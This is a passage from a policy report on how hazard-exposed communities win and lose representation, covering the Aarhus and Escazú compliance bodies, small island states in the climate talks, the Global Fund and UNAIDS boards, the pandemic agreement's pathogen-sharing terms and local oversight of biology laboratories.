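Other complainants have already used the finding. In July 2020 Spain extended the life of the Almaraz nuclear plant, less than 100 km from Portugal, to 2027 for one reactor and 2028 for the other. It consulted nobody in either country, and PAN, a small Portuguese party, complained. Landmark Chambers' *ACCC/C/2020/183 (Spain)* reports that Spain argued that neither Spanish nor EU law required an environmental assessment. The committee replied that the convention imposed a separate obligation, and that people in Portugal were plainly part of the public concerned. A right to be consulted is weaker than a Swedish municipality's veto, but here it covers more of the people at risk.

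### Governments control the committee's authority and money

Findings against a government gain most of their legal force when the Meeting of the Parties, the conference of all member governments, endorses them. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that an endorsed finding counts as the parties' shared interpretation of the treaty. The parties normally decide by consensus, and otherwise need a three-quarters majority. According to the European Commission, the EU holds 27 of the 48 votes. If everyone votes, 13 votes against are enough to block a decision, so the EU could block the endorsement of any finding by itself.

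A dispute in November 2025 showed how fragile this arrangement is. The previous month, the committee had found that Britain broke the convention by giving the public no say on its draft Brexit withdrawal law before the bill reached Parliament (Friends of the Earth, *UN committee finds UK breached Aarhus rights*, 2025). Britain refused to endorse the finding. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) presents the EU's proposal as a short delay, to an extra meeting in 2026, because governments needed time to study complex findings. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg describe a British attempt, with EU support, to put off discussion until 2029, and note that the committee had kept to the same timetable at the six previous meetings. After the committee's members protested, the parties postponed only the decision on Britain. When asked for a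 compliance plan the next spring, Britain replied that providing one would not be "appropriate" because the parties had never endorsed the finding (letter quoted in Landmark Chambers, *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, 2026).

At the same meeting, the European Commission withdrew its nominee to the committee, an official in its own legal service. The committee's chair had objected that a serving official would not be independent.

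Governments can also weaken the committee less visibly, by underfunding it. Their contributions are voluntary, the experts are unpaid, and only about $20,000 was available for 2026 when the parties met. The EU and its member states nevertheless proposed keeping contributions voluntary, and the other parties agreed. Martins believes that some governments are deliberately underfunding the system because they dislike its findings. A general cash shortage at the UN is also to blame, but the effect on complainants is the same. The committee has a record caseload, and it has rejected or closed 35% of the public's complaints without findings. A fixed levy, like the one Swedish reactor owners pay into the Nuclear Waste Fund, would make it harder for governments to underfund a body of this kind.

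### Protecting the people who complain

Rights to object are of little use to people who face arrest or murder for objecting. The Aarhus Convention forbids governments to penalise, persecute or harass anyone for using it. In 2021, two years after two Romanian forest rangers were murdered while responding to illegal logging, the parties created a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, who can write to governments, publicise cases and order protective measures. Michel Forst, the first rapporteur, had more than 100 complaints pending in mid-2026. The barristers' chambers No5 (2026) reports that his first referral to the committee concerned Britain. Azerbaijan forced a vote on his re-election, which he won by 41 to 1. The convention's secretariat has warned that his office would be the first to lose support if money ran out.

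Latin America and the Caribbean have a stronger rule. The Escazú Agreement, in force since 2021, contains the same three rights, and ECLAC's *Action Plan on Human Rights Defenders in Environmental Matters in Latin America* describes it as the first treaty with specific provisions to protect environmental defenders. Article 9 requires governments to guarantee defenders a safe environment to work in and to prevent, investigate and punish attacks on them, so the duty covers threats from ranchers, miners and criminal gangs as well as from officials. Anyone can complain to the agreement's compliance committee, and a government has four months to reply once the committee accepts the case.

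The region needs the stronger rule because most of the recorded attacks happen there. Global Witness, a campaign group, recorded 146 defenders killed or missing worldwide in 2024, about four-fifths of them in Latin America. Colombia had the most, with 48, and joined the agreement only that year. humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Environmental defenders and the Escazú Agreement* (2025) counted 17 parties in April 2025, and large countries such as Brazil had still not joined. It is too early to know whether Article 9 has saved anyone. A designer could sensibly combine Escazú's wider duty with Aarhus's single official who can act within days.

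### Hearings that change nothing

Critics say that procedural rights let governments hold a hearing and then do what they had already planned. Borssele is one example, and Doel, a Belgian nuclear plant close to the Dutch border, is another. In 2015 Belgium's parliament extended the operation of two of Doel's reactors by ten years without an environmental assessment. Campaigners sued, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Belgium should have carried out an assessment first. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the extension in 2020 but allowed the reactors to keep running while the government did the assessment. The government consulted people in Belgium and neighbouring countries, and parliament then confirmed the original extension. Both reactors closed in 2025, as planned ten years earlier.

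Surveys of the rules suggest that such cases are common. Landmark Chambers' *The Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Escazu* (2026) summarises a study of environmental assessment in 26 countries. Most consult the public before deciding, but only 23% have rules for telling people how, when and where to take part, and fewer than four in ten systematically regulate when people learn what happened to their comments. According to EEB, a federation of environmental groups, the Aarhus committee found that the European Commission was still failing to ensure public participation in national energy and climate plans after a decade of promises.

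Defenders of procedural rights also have some good evidence. WISE (2024), an anti-nuclear network, credits the Aarhus Convention with a crucial part in making the nuclear industry more open. The committee's criticism led the EU to change its law on access to justice in 2021. In Sweden, objections about copper canisters forced the nuclear waste company to produce more evidence. Other effects may go unseen, because a developer who expects objections can drop a bad site before announcing it.

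Procedural rights seem to improve information and general rules more reliably than they change the outcome of a particular project. Timing explains much of the difference. Swedish objectors raised their doubts about the canisters before the government had decided, while Dutch residents commented six years after their government had signed its agreement. An assessment of a consultation should therefore consider whether the authority could still refuse when the consultation opened, and what consequences it would have faced for refusing. A duty to answer comments in writing also helps. The Aarhus committee commended the Dutch minister for grouping and answering comments clearly in 2013, though his answers also showed that he had consulted too late.

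### The island states' alliance

No single authority licenses the emissions that cause climate change, so the people it threatens have no equivalent of Borssele's licensing ministry to petition. Their governments have had to seek influence in the UN climate negotiations.

The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, has 39 members. They make up about a fifth of the parties to the UN climate convention but have less than 1% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would give them almost no influence. But the parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so most decisions need consensus, which makes an objection from a fifth of them hard to ignore.

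A delegation of three cannot attend a dozen meetings at once, so the alliance's members divide up the subjects and negotiate from shared positions, with help from outside lawyers and scientists. Early on, they won a reserved seat on the bureau that manages the conferences, alongside the seats of the UN's regional groups.

Their largest success was the temperature goal. Big economies had settled on limiting warming to 2°C, which would leave some atolls uninhabitable. The alliance campaigned for 1.5°C, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement committed governments to "pursuing efforts" towards it. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had organised a coalition of rich and poor countries to press for the lower limit. He had seen the flash of the Castle Bravo nuclear test as a boy, and he also pushed for his country's cases against the nuclear-armed states.

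The islands won the goal, but governments have not cut emissions enough to meet it. In 1994 the islands proposed that rich countries cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set a target of about 5%, with a later deadline. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that governments' pledges, if kept, would still allow 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century.

Consensus also protects small states less than it seems to. At the end of the 2023 conference in Dubai, the chair declared the main decision adopted while the alliance's negotiators were still outside agreeing on their position. Samoa's Anne Rasmussen, who led them, told the hall that the small islands had not been in the room. Delegates gave her a standing ovation but did not reopen the decision. A year later in Baku, the islands and the least developed countries walked out of talks on climate finance.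 The islands wanted at least $39 billion a year set aside for them. The final deal promised developing countries $300 billion a year by 2035 but set aside no specific amount for the islands.

### Three kinds of seat in the climate regime

The climate regime also gives places to non-state groups and reserves others for the most vulnerable states. The table compares three arrangements.

| Place | Who fills it | What the holder can do |
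|---|---|---|
| Observer constituency | Organisations in one of nine recognised groups | Speak at set times and attend workshops, with no part in the decision |
| Working group of the Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform | Seven people chosen by Indigenous peoples, beside seven chosen by governments | Agree or block the group's work, which does not bind the negotiators |
| Board of the loss and damage fund | 26 members chosen by governments, including two for small islands and two for least developed countries | Vote on rules and grants |

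The climate talks began with two observer constituencies, one for business and one for environmental groups. According to RIFS's *Unequal Voices in international Climate governance* (2025), Indigenous peoples, trade unions, women, young people and farmers later won their own. Local governments and researchers have the other two. Each constituency gets guaranteed speaking time regardless of its size, which matters because business has four times as many registered organisations as Indigenous peoples. Sharman adds that more than two-thirds of accredited organisations come from the Global North. Groups from poorer countries often lack money for travel or cannot get visas, while some companies' representatives attend as members of national delegations, where they are harder to count. Displaced people, migrants, the elderly and the urban poor have no constituency.

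The Indigenous members of the working group serve on much more equal terms with governments. Governments created the platform alongside the Paris Agreement in 2015 and set up its working group in 2018. Indigenous peoples in each of seven world regions choose one member. The original 14 seats were split equally between Indigenous and government members, with none for local communities, although the platform's name includes them. The group has one Indigenous and one governmental co-chair and works by consensus, so neither side can overrule the other. But its task is to share knowledge and advise, and it cannot set an emissions target.

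The loss and damage fund pays for harm from climate change that countries could not avoid or adapt to, such as the destruction of a town by a hurricane. Vanuatu proposed something similar for the island states in 1991, and governments agreed to create the fund in 2022. Developed countries hold 12 of the board's 26 seats and developing countries hold 14. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs four-fifths of those voting. When all 26 vote, that means 21 votes, so six members can block a decision. The island states and least developed countries have four seats between them and need two allies to block, while the developed countries have twice the votes they need. Residents of a flooded village can attend only as observers, so the board represents exposed states more fully than exposed people.

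The reserved seats may still have helped. When the board set rules in 2025 for its first $250 million of grants, it reserved at least half for small islands and least developed countries, the kind of guarantee they had failed to get in Baku. Donors could agree to this easily because the sum was so small. By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million in total and had not yet paid all of it. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, left the board in March 2025. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimate that unavoidable climate losses in developing countries will reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. At the lower figure, the total pledged would cover about one day of losses. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about warming and adaptation, and aid and insurance will meet some of the cost, but no allocation of seats could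 make up for a shortfall of that size.

### The students' question to the World Court

Twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu decided in 2019 to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. Individuals cannot use the court, so the students wrote to Pacific governments. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, took up the idea.

The students asked for an advisory opinion, in which the court answers a legal question from a UN body. This did not require other states' consent, the lack of which had defeated most of the Marshall Islands' cases. A request needs only a majority in the General Assembly, where Vanuatu and the United States each have one vote. Vanuatu spent years gathering support, while the students built a youth campaign in other regions. More than 130 states co-sponsored the request, and the assembly adopted it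 without a vote in March 2023. Ninety-six states took part in the hearings in December 2024.

The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, and held that each country's national target must reflect its highest possible ambition. All states, including those outside the climate treaties, also have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. A government that fails to control emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. If so, it must stop, and it may owe reparations to the states it has injured. Those states would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage, which will be difficult because every country has contributed to the warming.

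Kiribati, Tuvalu, Nauru and Fiji had helped to keep such claims open when they joined the climate convention in the 1990s, by declaring that joining gave up none of their rights over harm from climate change. The Marshall Islands, by contrast, had signed away its people's nuclear claims in 1986. Rich countries later insisted on a statement that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation, but the court held that the ordinary law of state responsibility still applies.

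An advisory opinion is not binding, so its effect depends on how others use it. In early 2026 Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a draft resolution on implementing the opinion, over American objections. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in a case Greenpeace brought on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court found that the Netherlands had protected the islanders from climate change less well than its residents in Europe, and ordered binding emissions targets. The judgment rests mainly on European human rights law, and Greenpeace might well have won without the advisory opinion.

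States exposed to other hazards could also ask the UN General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, since the assembly may refer any legal question to the court. In 1996, answering a request the assembly made in 1994, the court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Nuclear-armed states kept their weapons, but climate policy may be easier to influence through the courts, because national judges regularly review energy policy and almost never review nuclear strategy.

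### How the United States dismantled its environmental justice bodies

Exposed groups can also lose representation they have already won. From the 1990s, American governments built up offices and advisory councils for *environmental justice*, the effort to stop pollution falling mainly on poor and minority communities. President Trump removed most of the federal structure in 2025. How easily he could remove each part depended largely on its legal basis.

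| Protection | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| White House Environmental Justice Advisory Council | Presidential order, 2021 | Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| Agencies' duty to address harm to minority and low-income communities | Presidential order, 1994 | Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 |
| Environmental justice offices at the Environmental Protection Agency | Mainly agency decisions | The agency announced their closure in March 2025 |
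| Grants of about $3 billion for affected communities | Act of Congress, 2022 | The agency cancelled grants, and Congress repealed the programme in July 2025 |
| Ban on discrimination by bodies that receive federal money | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | The act stands, but the Justice Department dropped its rules against unintended discriminatory effects |
| Community members on local chemical emergency committees | Act of Congress, 1986 | Still law |

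The advisory council let people from polluted neighbourhoods advise the White House directly, but a president could end it with a single signature, and did. Statutes held up better on the whole. The 1986 act, which Congress passed after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, requires chemical plants to disclose hazardous substances and local emergency committees to include community groups, and a president cannot repeal it alone. But the protection under a statute can be weakened while the statute stays in force. The National Environmental Policy Act still obliges federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, but the White House withdrew the general rules for applying it, and several agencies then made public comment on draft studies optional. The grants show that an act of Congress is also vulnerable when the president's party controls Congress, especially if the act only provides money.

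State laws gave some communities additional protection. New Jersey's 2020 law requires the state to refuse permits for certain new polluting plants, such as incinerators, if they would add disproportionately to the burden on an already polluted community. The state may still grant a permit if the plant serves a compelling public interest in that community. Nothing Trump signed in 2025 changed the law's requirements.

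Treaties vary even more than statutes in how easily they can be undone. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office and out of the UN climate convention in January 2026. But only Congress can end the fishing rights that tribes in what is now Washington State kept when they gave up most of their land in treaties of 1854 and 1855. Tribes there manage the salmon fishery jointly with the state, and in 2018 they defended a court order requiring the state to replace road culverts that keep salmon from swimming upstream.

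## Public health governance: affected communities as voting members

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria finances treatment and prevention in poorer countries, and people affected by those diseases have a full vote on its board. Few other exposed groups have a comparable vote. People with HIV won their vote after a campaign that began in the United States in 1983, when AIDS had no treatment and most people diagnosed with it died within a couple of years.

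### From patients to committee members

In June 1983 about a dozen men with AIDS met at a health conference in Denver and wrote down what they wanted from doctors, the public and each other. They objected to the word "victims" and said they were only occasionally "patients". Their recommendations, reproduced in the HIV Caucus' *The Denver Principles*, call on people with AIDS to choose their own representatives, take part "at every level of decision-making" and serve on the boards of organisations that provide care. A board seat normally carries a vote, so they were asking for more than the Marshallese or the Samoans had asked of the UN.

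By the late 1980s, the decisions that mattered most to people with AIDS concerned drug trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for many of the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which drugs could go on sale. In the main trial of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, 19 of the 137 people taking a placebo died, compared with one of the 145 taking AZT. The trial proved that the drug worked, at least in the short term, but it also showed people with AIDS the danger of being given the placebo. Many trials excluded anyone taking other medicines, so a patient might have to give up a drug that prevented pneumonia to join. Some participants had their pills analysed or shared them with others, which could ruin the results and so gave researchers a practical reason to listen to patients.

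On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters, led by the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Later that month the agency published rules for approving drugs for life-threatening diseases more quickly. Officials had already been working on those rules, so ACT UP deserves only part of the credit. Its influence on later changes is clearer. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, backed a "parallel track" that would let people who could not join a trial take the experimental drug. Patients began receiving the drug ddI outside trials that autumn, two years before the FDA licensed it. After another large protest, at the NIH in May 1990, the network that ran the government's AIDS trials opened its committees to people with HIV.

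The sociologist Steven Epstein, who wrote a history of the campaign, attributes much of its success to activists learning enough science to argue with researchers about methods. The activists knew, as the trial designers did not, that ordinary patients often had several illnesses and were taking several drugs. They persuaded many researchers that strict entry rules therefore produced results of little use to those patients.

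Faster access also had drawbacks. In 1993 a large European trial found that starting AZT early brought no lasting benefit, and some activists began to worry that patients were taking poorly tested drugs. The next year the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a bigger trial before approving the first of a new class of drugs, and other activists denounced it for delaying treatment. Both sides included people with HIV. The best-known activists were also mostly white, educated gay men. Women had to campaign separately against a definition of AIDS that left out illnesses specific to them, and the government added invasive cervical cancer only in 1993.

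### UNAIDS: five seats without a vote

At a summit in Paris on 1 December 1994, 42 governments issued a declaration endorsing the greater involvement of people living with HIV, a principle usually shortened to GIPA. The declaration did not specify how much involvement was enough or give anyone a way to complain about too little. The principle's first major test was the board of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS, which started work in 1996.

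UNAIDS was the first UN programme to give civil society formal representation on its governing body, according to its *NGO/civil society participation in PCB*. The board has 38 seats. Governments hold 22, UN agencies and the World Bank hold 11, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) hold five, including three for NGOs from developing countries. Only the governments vote. The board's procedures, set out in *PCB Modus Operandi* (2020), allow the NGOs to take part in meetings but not in "the formal decision-making process".

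The five have more influence than that wording suggests, because the board usually works by consensus and an NGO delegate sits on the small bureau that prepares its meetings. They also have some independence from governments, because the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation recruits its own successors and the board's approval is a formality under the UN resolution that created the seats. The governments can still adopt a decision that all five oppose.

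### The Global Fund: twenty votes in two groups

Governments and private donors set up the Global Fund in 2002. UNAIDS claims in *PCB-57, Dec 2025, registration* (2025) that its mixed board influenced the fund's design. The fund went further than UNAIDS by giving votes to NGOs from the start and, about two years later, to affected communities.

The by-laws of the Global Fund (2016), last amended in 2022 in the published copy, provide for 20 voting members, with one vote each, and eight non-voting members. The voting members are split evenly between a donor group and an implementer group. The donor group consists of eight donor governments or groups of governments, one private company representative and one private foundation. The implementer group consists of seven representatives of developing countries, two NGO delegations (one from developing countries and one from developed countries)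 and the communities delegation. The communities' member must belong to an NGO and either live with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The current list in Global Fund's *Constituencies* still has ten voting seats for each group.

The board tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion passes only if two-thirds of the members present in each of the two groups support it. Each group has ten members, so when everyone is present a motion needs seven votes from each, and four members of either group can block it.

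The two NGO delegations and the communities delegation therefore need one ally to block a decision. If all 20 members voted in a single pool, a motion would need 14 votes to pass and seven could block it, so the same three delegations would need four allies. Starting from its own vote alone, the communities delegation needs three allies instead of six. Dividing the board into groups roughly halves the support an exposed group needs to block a decision, without giving it extra seats.

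Absences can also help, because the by-laws allow a meeting to go ahead when a majority of each group, at least six members, attends.

| Implementer group members present | Votes needed to pass | Members needed to block | Allies the three delegations need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If two of the seven developing-country members are absent, the three delegations can block a motion by themselves. This will not happen often, because members can send alternates. Abstentions matter more, because the rule counts members present, not votes cast, so, read literally, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The three delegations therefore need only one government to abstain, which is usually easier for a diplomat than voting against a donor.

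The three NGO and community delegations have limited power to block decisions. The seven developing-country members are exactly enough to carry the implementer group when everyone attends, so if they agree, they can ignore the other three. The NGO and community votes become important when those governments split. Even then, the three delegations can't get anything adopted without seven votes in the donor group, where they have none. This arrangement is useful to an exposed group that mainly needs to stop bad decisions, but one that needs money still has to persuade donors.

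The board also takes some decisions by e-mail, on a "no-objection" basis. A motion then passes unless four members of one group object. Silence counts as agreement, so an absent or hesitant government no longer helps the objectors. A motion to refuse funding, however, passes unless four members of each group object. If the board used this procedure to turn down a grant, all ten implementers could object and would still need four members of the donor group to join them to block the refusal.

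### Who fills the communities' seat, and what it has achieved

Under the by-laws, each constituency decides how to choose its board member, subject to any minimum standards the board sets. The communities delegation advertises for people living with or affected by the three diseases, and existing members play a large part in selecting new ones. The delegation supplies the board member and an alternate. The millions of people it represents do not vote on who joins it, and most have probably never heard of it.

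One seat also has to cover three very different diseases. HIV is lifelong and has produced strong patient networks. Tuberculosis is usually curable, so people who have had it tend to move on with their lives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, who cannot represent themselves on a board. HIV activists have been the most prominent, so the seat may represent the best-organised groups better than the most exposed ones.

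Research on the seat's influence is mixed. The political scientist Garrett Wallace Brown studied the board's first years and concluded in 2010 that it had not achieved the equal deliberation it promised and that donors kept much of the power. This is unsurprising, since the United States has one vote in 20 but has often provided about a third of the money. Countries that apply for grants must also include affected people on the national committees that write the applications, and studies have often found these members outnumbered or short of information.

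The NGO and communities delegations pressed for policies that the fund later adopted, such as routing some grants through civil society as well as governments and paying for services run by affected people. Governments that treat drug users or gay men as criminals would have had little reason to propose these policies. The same organisations both voted and lobbied, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Still, when the communities' member has a vote, a donor who wants consensus has to find out what that member will accept.

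### What the funding cuts have done

International HIV funding fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, the lowest level in nearly two decades. According to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026), which summarises a UNAIDS report, the cuts interrupted medicine supplies and weakened community-run services. In Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, coverage of HIV prevention drugs fell by more than half in a year. The Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed, and raised $11.34 billion at its November 2025 fundraising summit against a target of $18 billion.

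None of this changed the communities' share of the votes, though they now vote on a smaller budget. The greater danger to their representation is that many of the organisations that supply delegates run clinics or needle exchanges on the same grants, so a cut in services also weakens their ability to send anyone. Anton Basenko, who leads an international network of people who use drugs, described needle programmes closing and warned that "if communities disappear, the HIV response disappears with them" in remarks UNAIDS (2026) published at the time of its mid-year board meeting.

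UNAIDS itself nearly closed. In June 2025 its board agreed to shrink the organisation in stages. DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS' future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans* reports that the plan cut the number of countries where it works from 84 to 54. In September the UN Secretary-General, trying to cut costs across the UN, proposed closing it by the end of 2026. The proposal surprised even board members, Devex reported, and more than 1,000 NGOs objected.

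The NGO delegation used its seats to argue that the Secretary-General had skipped a step. Its statement, which appears in IDPC's *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset* (2025), pointed out that people living with HIV had formal representation on the board and asked him to hear them directly. His deputy, Amina Mohammed, met the delegation. In her speech to the board that December, *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*, she said that donors faced genuine constraints and that other UN agencies could take over the work without diluting it. Her argument had some force, because AIDS deaths had fallen by 70% since 2004 and a separate agency for one disease is expensive. But most of those other agencies give people with HIV no place on their boards, so people with HIV could have lost their representation even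 if the services continued.

The board gave the question to a working group of 12, at least two of them from civil society. Under UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026), the group had to propose a form of governance that preserved the role of communities. Its members were to serve as independent experts, representing no constituency, and to work at least one day a week without pay. A salaried civil servant can do that, but a volunteer from a patients' organisation may not be able to.

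On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board unanimously rejected closure. allAfrica's *UN Board Rejects Plan to Phase Out UNAIDS, Opts for Reforms* (2026) reports that a new team will plan the restructuring and will include two community representatives nominated by the NGO delegation. These two will have clearer authorisation than the working group's independent experts had. They will help redesign an organisation whose secretariat staff has been cut by more than half, from 608 to 294, according to UA.News' *UNAIDS board rejects winding down programme, backs transformation* (2026).

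The NGOs got the result they wanted even though they could not vote. Several African governments that could vote had also objected, on the grounds that the Secretary-General was overriding the board. The seats gave the NGOs early information and a reason to insist on being heard, which probably helped them organise, but nobody can say whether the board would have decided differently without them.

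### Bargaining over pathogens

Governments also represent exposed people in global health, and some have found that control over pathogen samples and genetic sequences gives them more bargaining power than a vote. Vaccine companies need this material to respond to a new pathogen, and the country where it appears can refuse to share it.

In early 2007, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). By then the virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. For decades, laboratories around the world had sent influenza viruses free of charge to a network run by the WHO, and companies had used them to make vaccines. Supari had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without her government's permission. If a pandemic came, rich countries would buy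 the vaccine first, and Indonesians might get none.

Her critics replied that she was putting everyone, including Indonesians, at risk, because scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was adapting to spread between people. They were right about the danger. But when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic two years later, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, as Supari had predicted.

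In 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which tied the sharing of flu viruses to the sharing of vaccines. A vaccine manufacturer that wants samples from WHO's network of flu laboratories must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes or reserving 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs. No influenza pandemic has tested these contracts. They did not apply to COVID-19, which is caused by a different kind of virus, and many poor countries again waited months longer for vaccines than rich ones.

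The WHO Pandemic Agreement extends the idea to other pathogens. The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member state has one vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would have to give WHO access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they are producing, at least half of that as a donation. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people, so even if WHO sent them every dose it received, they would need to buy many more to get an equal share. This would still be a large improvement on 2021, when they had no guaranteed share.

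States left the hardest part of the agreement, the rules on access and benefits, for an annex, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. Most developing countries want standard, binding contracts like the ones for influenza. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* that the European Union opposes these contracts and that its negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a coalition of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had promised.

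Genetic sequences cause the most difficulty. A laboratory can design a vaccine from a sequence published online without touching the virus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, but then nobody could prove who owed what. There is a good case for openness, because Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 sequence in January 2020 and vaccine designers started work within days. African countries have proposed keeping data under national or regional control until a company signs a contract. That would secure the payment but could delay the response when an outbreak is doubling every few days. Registering users automatically and having them accept a contract before downloading would take very little time and would keep a record of who had the data.

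Negotiators had still not finished the annex when the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. They reported "significant progress" and scheduled three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Their deadline is now the May 2027 assembly, a year later than first planned. They also have to decide whether influenza belongs in the new system or stays in the old one, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

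Only the country that finds a pathogen can withhold samples, so a country that the pandemic reaches later has no such power, however many of its people may die. Withholding samples can also hurt the country that does it. Other countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa even after South Africa reported the Omicron variant within days of identifying it in November 2021. A treaty would give all the poorer countries a share without requiring any one of them to take that risk. But governments would still speak for their people, because nurses, patients and bereaved families have no vote in the talks.

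### Living beside the laboratory

People who live near research on dangerous organisms have occasionally had more direct power. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. The technique was new, and some Harvard biologists feared it might create a harmful microbe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council then asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments while a group of residents reviewed them.

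The city manager appointed eight people to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, including a doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the eight did recombinant DNA research. Over about four months they questioned scientists for and against it and had them debate each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The city council turned most of their advice into law the next month. It banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and set up a city committee to oversee the rest. Cambridge still requires permits for recombinant DNA research.

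The residents did not elect the board, and it could only advise. It was effective because the council could act on its advice and the research had stopped while the board deliberated. Scientists had wrongly predicted that frightened amateurs would ban the work. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, and some people in the industry credit the clear local rules, though two major universities were probably the greater attraction.

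Across the river in Boston, residents became involved much later. In 2003 the NIH agreed to help pay for a Boston University laboratory that would handle incurable viruses such as Ebola. The site was in the South End, next to Roxbury, a largely Black neighbourhood with many poor residents. Opponents asked why the laboratory had to be in a dense city. Trust fell further in January 2005, when the public learned that three workers in another of the university's laboratories had caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial infection, in 2004.

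Residents had no vote on the project, so they sued. In 2006 a state judge found that officials had approved the environmental review without properly considering a leak or other possible sites, and Massachusetts's highest court upheld the ruling in 2007. That November a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, judged the NIH's new risk assessment "not sound and credible". The university finished the building in 2008, but the NIH did not complete a better assessment until 2012. It found that the risk to the public was very low and that a rural site offered no important advantage. The courts accepted this assessment, and work at the highest level of containment began in 2018.

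The residents got a more thorough study and a delay of about ten years, but the choice of site was not reopened, because the building was already up by the time anyone properly studied the alternatives. Cambridge's inquiry took a few months and Boston's dispute took more than a decade, so early participation may also benefit laboratories. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Ebola is known to be deadly and the dangers of recombinant DNA were speculative.

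In the United States, an institution doing NIH-funded research with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community. The institution appoints these members, so they are not accountable to the community. In 2022, Boston University scientists reported that they had combined parts of two COVID-19 strains in a university laboratory and tested the result on mice. The university's committee and the city's health commission had approved the research, but most Bostonians first heard of it from the news. Even well-chosen local members would represent few of the people a leaked pandemic pathogen could infect.

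### Is HIV a special case?

Other exposed groups may be unable to copy what people with HIV did. A blood test has identified people with HIV since 1985. They were already ill and dying, which gave them an urgent reason to organise, and gay men in New York and San Francisco had political networks before the epidemic began. Researchers also needed them as trial participants. None of this is true of people who might starve after a nuclear war, who don't know that they are in that group and have not yet been harmed.

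Much of this is correct, so institutions cannot simply wait for such groups to demand a seat as ACT UP did. But people affected by malaria and tuberculosis got a share of the Global Fund's seat for affected communities without building a movement on the scale of the one for HIV. The fund's founders created the seat, and a delegation formed to fill it. Having a seat gave activists a reason to organise, though the HIV networks had to supply much of the experience.

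The residents of Cambridge were not suffering any harm either, but they faced a possible danger that nobody could measure, and the city still found eight of them to examine it. Membership was easy to define because everyone lived in one city. For a hazard that could reach any country, the nearest equivalent would be to define a constituency by region or by dependence on imported food and choose people from it before anything has happened.

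Survivors of earlier disasters can fill some of the gap, as atomic bomb survivors do in debates about nuclear war. They know what the harm is like and have organisations that can choose a spokesperson. But a survivor of Nagasaki has different interests from a farmer in Kenya who is at risk of famine, and someone who lost a parent to COVID-19 in Milan may now live in a country that would be among the first to get the next vaccine.

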